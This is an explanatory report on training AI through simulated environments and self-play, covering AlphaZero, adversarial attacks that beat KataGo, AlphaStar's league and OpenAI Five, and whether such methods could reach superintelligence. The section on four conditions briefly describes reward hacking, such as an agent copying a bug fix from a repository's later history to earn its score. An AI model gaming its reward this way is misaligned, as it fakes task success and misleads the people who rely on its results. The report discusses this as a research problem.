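# Training AI in simulated environments, and whether it could produce superintelligence

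## What do simulated environments, self-play and superintelligence mean?

Training in simulated environments is a way of building AI systems in which a program learns a task by practising it. The program, or agent, observes a situation, acts, and observes what follows, and a number called the reward measures how well it did. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, such as a simulated chessboard, a model of a road, or an isolated computer with faulty code on it, together with the rules that decide what happens next and what earns reward. Some researchers expect this kind of practice to take AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, and investors have funded the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the start-up is valued at $5 billion, was co-founded by the researcher David Silver, and wants to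 build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error that makes rewarded actions more likely. In noughts and crosses, for example, the agent observes the board and puts a cross on an empty square, the opponent makes a move, and the agent observes the new board. When the game ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss or a draw.

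To learn from that number, the agent keeps a table with one entry for every possible board, holding its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Finished boards have entries of 1 or 0, and all the others start at 0.5. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is to move to the board with the highest entry, apart from an occasional random move, without which it would never discover that it had underrated a board. After each deliberate move it shifts the entry for the earlier board a little way towards the entry for the later one:

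$$V(\text{earlier}) \leftarrow V(\text{earlier}) + \alpha\,[V(\text{later}) - V(\text{earlier})]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, say 0.1. If the agent wins from a board rated 0.5, that board's entry rises to 0.55. The next time play passes through that board, the entry for the board one move earlier rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, the effect of wins and losses spreads back to the opening moves. The policy uses the table to choose moves, so the agent plays better.

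Most problems have far too many situations for a table, so a neural network takes its place. The general form stays the same. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of environments for language-model agents, describe an environment by its possible states and actions, a transition function (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action), a reward function, and a rule for how much of the state the agent can see. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

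$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Whoever supplies the transition and reward functions has therefore settled what there is to learn.

A language model, by contrast, first trains by predicting the next word of a human-written passage and is adjusted according to how its prediction compares with the actual word. Li and colleagues call this an open loop because the model's output has no effect on what comes next and the model never experiences the consequences of a mistake. The target is also always something a person has already written. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue from this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation can reach competent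 human performance on many tasks, but that human data doesn't contain the theorems and technologies nobody has found yet. Data from an agent's own practice can improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

AI labs today combine the two methods. They first train a model to predict text and then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which an action may be a paragraph of reasoning, a command or a click.

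### Simulators, world models and sandboxes

People use "simulated environment" for several different things, which differ in what computes the next state. In a simulator, code written by people computes it, such as the rules of chess or a physics engine that calculates where a robot's arm goes when a motor turns. In a world model, a neural network computes it, having learned to predict what follows an action. A software sandbox hardly simulates anything, because it is a working computer system, sealed off from everything else, in which the agent's commands actually run and files change.

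Coded environments take a lot of work to write, but they keep track of what has happened. A world model can produce situations that nobody programmed, but it is less reliable. *EnvScaler* (2026), which presents a method for generating coded environments automatically, says that language models used as simulators produce made-up details, contradict their earlier output and keep no lasting record of the state. For example, an agent might buy the last item in a simulated shop and then find it still on sale. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of language models as simulators, attributes such failures to a basic mismatch between models that generate plausible text and environments that follow exact logic.

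The main families of training environment are these:

- Board and video games, such as Go and StarCraft II, where the rules fix the score.
- Multi-agent worlds, where the next state depends on what several agents do at once, as in RoboFactory, a setting in which simulated robots handle objects together.
- Robot and driving simulators, such as MetaDrive, which confronts a simulated car with varied traffic.
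- AI-generated worlds, such as the one in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), where a language model served as the environment in some 4,000 settings absent from its own training.
- Software and tool environments, for instance a code repository frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail, with a reward for making them pass.
- Proof checkers, such as the one AlphaProof worked with, which accept a proof only if every step follows.

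The families overlap (Go has two players, and a driving simulator can be a neural network). They also differ in how reliably the reward reflects whether a result is right. A verifier is a program or model that checks the result and so supplies the reward. A proof checker is about as strict as verifiers get, while a test suite is looser because bad code can pass it.

### Self-play

In self-play, the agent's opponent at noughts and crosses is a copy of the agent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The agent no longer needs people to supply expert games. Its opponent also improves as it does, so the two are always about equally strong. Researchers call a sequence of tasks that adjusts to the learner in this way an automatic curriculum.

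Zhang and colleagues describe the many variants of self-play as one procedure. It keeps a population of policies, trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that population, adds the new policy, measures how the members perform against one another, and adjusts how often each one serves as an opponent. The older policies matter because in some games, strategies beat one another in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that only played its latest self could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting better overall.

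The simplest setting for self-play is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In chess and Go, which are both zero-sum, self-play has produced programs stronger than the best human players, most famously DeepMind's AlphaZero.

The meaning of "self-play" is less clear outside such games. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of AlphaGo-style methods in other fields, found the term used in different senses and suggested that this was because it had no accepted definition. In a single-player puzzle, for example, an agent can earn its reward by beating the score of an earlier version of itself. The review prefers to call this "self-competition" and keeps "self-play" for games with several players. Work on language models needs a wider definition, because one copy of a model may write the problems that another copy solves. Under this definition, self-play is any training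 in which the agent's opponents, partners or task-setters are copies or past versions of itself.

### Superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the training methods. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", so his standard was the single cleverest person. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

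*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets a much higher standard. It defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The example is limited to 2010 technology because people with newer technology could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

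The key words are "virtually all". Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They still treat superintelligence as something to come, even though their list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and nearly a thousand security flaws found in the Linux kernel.

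Behind the informal wording stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which happens to use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could in principle run. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can calculate the score, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a basis for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. The formula still shows why mastering Go counts for so little, since Go is one term in an infinite sum.

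### Four conditions

This report examines the claim that an agent practising in simulation can keep improving until it is superintelligent, limited by computing power and no longer by the supply of human data. Four things would have to be true for this to happen, and the following sections check them against the experiments.

Training tasks must get harder as the model improves. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has a language model attempt the same task many times and credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the success gets a credit of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so the model shifts strongly towards whatever worked. If all 64 fail, or all 64 succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people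 in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, report that builders want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Any fixed set of tasks therefore eventually stops being useful. In Go, self-play supplies new tasks automatically, but in most other fields a person or another system has to create them.

The rewards must also stay correct. An agent under training will take any route to a high score, including exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug may look through the repository's later history and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality in an environment. Silver and Sutton argue that human judges don't solve the problem, because an agent cannot discover strategies its raters fail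 to appreciate. They want rewards that come from consequences, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. But harder tasks tend to be harder to check. Tests can show that a program runs, but they are a poor guide to whether it is well designed.

The skills must also transfer, meaning that practice has to improve performance on tasks outside the training. Superintelligence covers virtually everything people do, and nobody can build an environment for every task. Silver and Sutton themselves describe the successes of the game-playing era as narrow. There are doubts about newer environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities.

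Finally, what the agent learns must work in the real world. Chess programs meet this condition easily, because a simulated chessboard has the same rules as a real one. But a simulated road leaves things out, and a policy that relies on the simulator's version may fail on a real street. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Silver and Sutton think the gap involves more than physics. They write that the agents of the game-playing era never got from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose letting agents learn from long streams of experience in the real world, so expecting simulation alone to be enough goes beyond what they claim.

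## How does self-play produce play stronger than any human's?

Board games meet most of these conditions easily, but the result of a game gives the learner very little information. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves and ends in a single number, which doesn't show which moves won it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, gets far more information from each game by searching ahead before every move and then training on what the search found.

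### How AlphaZero trains itself

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, built the program around one neural network. It takes a board position $s$ and gives two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for every possible move, and $v$ estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Training starts with random values for $\theta$, so at first both outputs are noise.

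Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which in training consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves through positions the search has already visited until it comes to a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses that value to update the average for every move along the line. At each step on the way down it picks the move $a$ with the highest total under this rule, which comes from AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero:

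$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value, for the player making move $a$, of the simulations that have gone through that move. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave the move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum under the square root is the number of tries for all moves $b$ from that position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much weight exploration gets. The second part of the total is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and a move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more.

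Suppose the search has made 16 tries from a position with three legal moves, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, which gives:

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 / 13 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 4 / 4 = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation follows B, even though A has both the higher probability and the better average so far. If the simulation reaches a position worth +0.45, B's average rises to 0.15 and the search tries B again. If the position is worth −0.35, B's average falls to −0.05 and the search goes back to A.

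After 800 simulations, the program converts the number of times it tried each move into new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If it tried A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, then $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, while the network's first guess was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are usually better because the search takes into account what happens after each move. The network may give a high probability to a capture that loses the queen two moves later, but the positions that follow the capture get low values.

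The program plays both sides of the game like this, choosing its moves from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end, the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position from the game then becomes a training example with two correct answers attached, the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this loss smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

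The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, this error is 0.64. The second term multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and changes the sign. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example it starts at 1.09 and would fall to 0.75 if the network reproduced the search's probabilities exactly. The last term, in which $c$ is a small constant, penalises large values in $\theta$ to keep the network from merely memorising its examples.

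The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches. A single evaluation now captures part of what previously took 800 to find, and the next 800 build on that. Searching still improves play greatly at the end of training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

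This is the clearest known case of computing power replacing human data. But to look ahead, the program must know exactly what position follows each move, and few other fields allow such exact prediction. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the AlphaZero paper, lists what the program gets from its makers: the full rules, which it uses to simulate moves and to end and score games; a network shaped to fit the board's grid; and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much random noise the program adds to vary its games.

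### From backgammon to Go

In the early 1990s, a backgammon program became the first to come close to the best humans through self-play, and it used very little search. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the program, a small neural network that learned much like the noughts-and-crosses table in the previous section. Given only the raw board, a network with 40 internal units reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games against itself. This matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and had some expert concepts built in.

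Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the same built-in concepts, and it became far stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Version 1.0 lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 by 7 points over 38, and version 2.1 by 1 point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play certain opening rolls. For about 30 years, they had answered these rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it with success, and slotting almost vanished from tournaments.

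Tesauro thought self-play worked in backgammon partly because the dice force the program into varied positions, whether or not it would choose them. In a game without dice, self-play might stay within a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, avoided that danger by starting from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from online games until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved it by playing it against earlier versions of itself, and the improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. They trained a separate network to estimate who would win,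 using 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game. With these networks and search combined, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

In that work, the network trained only on human moves unexpectedly suggested better moves to the search than the network that had gone on to train by self-play, even though the second network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

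Unlike earlier versions, AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

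Silver and colleagues also tested whether human games had helped or limited play by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences from human play and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned to handle ladders, which are long capturing sequences, only late in training, even though people teach them to beginners.

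AlphaZero removed features specific to Go, such as rotating and mirroring boards to multiply the training data, and used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go with only small adjustments. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go. The games were generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, so generating the chess games would have taken a single chip about five years. The program played 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi during training.

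Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the strongest specialised programs. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero. It examined only 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its network steered the search towards the most promising moves.

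AlphaZero used the same training method for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the one that plays chess cannot play Go. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong, after decades of programs built for one game. Only the training method was general, however, and the experiments don't show whether skill learned in one game carries over to another.

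### Why the method suits two-player zero-sum games

In these games, self-play gives the system an opponent of about its own strength throughout training, from random play to superhuman play. The rules decide every result, so the system cannot win by fooling a judge.

Two-player zero-sum games also have a best way to play, in a strong sense. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are at equilibrium when they choose each option at random a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the fair value of the game, on average, against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, because two of them can act in ways that hurt a third.

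How far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium has a standard measure, exploitability. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines it as

$$\epsilon = \frac{\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2^*) - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2)}{2}$$

where $\sigma_1^*$ and $\sigma_2^*$ are the strategies under test, $u_1$ is the first player's expected payoff, and the maximum and minimum run over everything each player could do instead. Suppose both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, for a stake of one point. Either of them could switch to always playing paper, which would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. The exploitability is therefore 0.25. If both choose evenly, it is zero.

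Chess and Go are simpler than rock-paper-scissors in one respect, because both players see the whole board and neither needs to randomise. Every position has a definite result under perfect play, but that result is hard to find. A game of Go has about 150 turns, with about 250 possible moves at each, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences.

There are proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium. For instance, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one for a family of methods whose running time grows as a polynomial in the number of states. Theorists consider that fast, but Go has around $10^{172}$ states, so the proof gives no guarantee about a program that anyone could train.

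In games small enough to check, results seem to match the theory. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studied an agent for a three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. At several points in its training, the researchers froze the agent and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. These opponents won about one point per round against the agent after 10,000 training steps, and less the longer it had trained.

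Few programs face a test like that. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a work on learning in games, notes that outside poker, much of the field measures success by results against fixed programs or human players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle agents, which exploit their opponents' particular flaws but have serious flaws of their own. AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish and Elmo were tests of this kind. They showed that it beat the best available players, but nobody had yet looked for a player designed to beat it.

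### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program open to the public, which trains by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The adversary played thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but it couldn't look inside the network. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary self-play program assumes its opponent plays the way it does. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

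The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, those stones cancelled the territory around them. Human players would remove them before counting, so a sceptic could call the wins a technicality. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

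The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, and this one won without relying on a technicality. The adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. Its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

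The second adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo with no search. With about 4,000 simulations per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, KataGo still lost 97.3% of games. With ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles disappear at high levels of skill in games like Go, but this one did not.

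The weakness didn't depend on the attacker having unlimited practice against an opponent that couldn't adapt. That kind of practice might reveal exploitable habits in a human champion too. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without any computer help. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the same method against several other leading Go programs. The defence is easy to explain to a novice, so it is hard to blame the failure on the difficulty of the game.

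The mathematics above shows why self-play can produce a program that plays well on average but still has exploitable gaps. A win rate is an average over the games actually played, while exploitability depends on the opponent best able to beat the program. In self-play, the opponent is always equally strong but also makes the same mistakes. Both sides misjudge a ring of stones in the same way, so neither tries to capture one and the mistake doesn't lose them games. Tesauro had described this danger nearly three decades earlier, for games without dice.

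### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

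In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up with a systematic study of defences. They asked whether a defended program would stop making blunders that a human would avoid, whether it would take a lot of computation to find an opponent that beats it, and whether extra thinking time would help it avoid losing.

The researchers began with Wu's method, which had been running for a year. A retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations, though its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work from the research institute FAR.AI. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This adversary won 91% of games at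 512 simulations. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. The researchers then trained one more ring-building adversary, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even at 65,536 simulations.

Since each patch stopped only the attack it was made for, they next automated the process. For nine rounds they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had already met, but the ninth adversary, trained last, still won 42% at 65,536 simulations. A new adversary that had played no part in the earlier rounds won 81% at 512 simulations, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended KataGo. Its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the defence had helped, but KataGo hadn't learned to stop attacks of this kind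 in general. The adversaries all captured rings of slightly different shapes. The differences hardly matter to a human player, yet KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

Wu had suggested that the fault might lie in KataGo's type of neural network. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games against an adapted ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5%. This rules out convolution as the cause and leaves the self-play process as a likely candidate, although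 the researchers could not rule out a deeper problem with neural networks in general.

By their three standards, the defences had made attacks require more computation and extra thinking time more useful, but none had made KataGo as reliable as humans in positions that amateurs handle easily. At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of AlphaZero-style programs. That study instead uses a solver to prove the outcome of a position, but its proofs cover only local problems, not whole games.

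Tseng and colleagues remain fairly hopeful that Go can be made safe from such attacks. Defending against any one attack takes little computing once someone has found it, so defending against a large enough collection might cover them all. Finding the attacks is harder, and in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing as the defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less computing-intensive way to search for weaknesses, called MADRID. It looks for situations in which an agent blunders, and it doesn't need to train an opponent.

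The other route is to change the training so that the program meets a wider range of opponents from the start. Both groups of researchers point to methods that keep a population of different strategies, and to DeepNash, a program that directly approximates an equilibrium. DeepNash has done this in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. Neither group tried these methods on KataGo, and Wang and colleagues expect population training to need more computation than plain self-play.

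## What have simulated worlds with many agents produced?

In 2019, DeepMind trained a population of different players for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Plain self-play does poorly in that game because many of its strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why self-play can go in circles

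An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only the latest version of itself can cycle through the three options forever, while its record against that version shows constant success. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's own account of its StarCraft program, calls the underlying problem forgetting, meaning that an agent that stops playing an old opponent may lose the ability to beat it.

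One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against an even mixture of all its past versions. Once the mixture holds equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, each option wins as often as it loses, so training no longer favours any of them. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. But an agent with hundreds of past versions plays most of its games against opponents it already beats almost every time, and DeepMind found that this method didn't produce strong StarCraft players either.

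### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league in which some agents tried to win and others tried to expose those agents' weaknesses. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three sides, trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against past versions of the main agents that they had forgotten how to beat and old opponents that had exploited them.

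When a main agent $A$ needed a past opponent, the program picked opponent $B$ from the candidates $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose $p$ is 2 and the agent beats three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. It then plays them 1%, 28% and 71% of the time. An opponent that it always beats gets no games at all, but comes back into rotation if the agent starts losing to it.

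Three "main exploiters" trained only against the main agents, so they could use strategies that would lose to everybody else. Once an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it could find a different strategy. Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat the whole league. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Vinyals attributed this habit to reinforcement learning in general but "especially" to the exploiters.

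Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and the league grew to almost 900 players. AlphaStar then played people anonymously on the game's official server, under limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once. It reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three sides, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and the opponent selection described above. But its win rate against whichever past version beat it most often averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

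Human data made a much bigger difference. Every agent in the league started as a network that had learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games, and this network alone was better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, the agents were penalized for straying far from this network's choices and got extra reward for following build orders taken from human games. Without any human data, the rating fell to 149, below the 418 of the weakest opponent built into the game.

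Good strategies are hard to discover in StarCraft because an agent has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. An agent that fights well with ground troops but has never learned to use aircraft will do worse at first if it builds them, so it goes back to ground troops. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the long sequence of actions that would show aircraft to be worthwhile. The league can keep agents from forgetting a strategy, but only after it has been found.

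The tests on the official server also didn't show how AlphaStar would have done against people who could study it. Its final version played 30 games as each side, against opponents who didn't know they were playing it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said at the time that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five

In the same period, OpenAI built a program that learned to play Dota 2 without imitating human games. In the game, two teams of five "heroes" fight over a map for about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of 159 million adjustable numbers, with a separate copy controlling each hero. The program played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Its training used no exploiters, and it didn't search ahead as AlphaZero does.

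A game takes about 20,000 steps, so a single reward for winning would give the agent little information about which actions helped. The designers therefore added smaller rewards for things such as collecting resources, and subtracted the other team's rewards to keep the game zero-sum. They also had to choose the discount factor $\gamma$, which makes distant rewards count for less. With steps of 0.133 seconds, a $\gamma$ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. The agent won more often after further training with a horizon of six to twelve minutes, which suggests that it was learning from consequences thousands of steps away.

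OpenAI (2019) reported that the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games in ten months. An earlier version, with about 10,000 years of practice, had lost to professionals in 2018. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one, an improvement OpenAI attributed mainly to eight times as much training computation. In April 2019, the new version beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

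OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that opponents quit, and 99% of the games that people played to the end. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. This is better evidence of robustness than one match against champions, but it is a weaker test than KataGo faced, because nobody trained a program to beat the final version.

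These results cover a reduced form of the game. The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. Training had hardly slowed when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, so it tried 25. After several weeks the program played the added heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but it was improving too slowly to be ready for the match, and OpenAI hadn't established why.

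AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both relied on human knowledge, unlike AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone. AlphaStar learned from recorded human games, and people wrote OpenAI Five's rewards and scripts.

### Agents that set one another problems

Professional designers spent years making StarCraft and Dota 2. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that hand-made environments limit what an agent can learn, and that agents can overcome this limit by creating problems for one another. Their example is a one-player version of Go in which the goal is to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones, turns this into a game that has kept people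 occupied for thousands of years.

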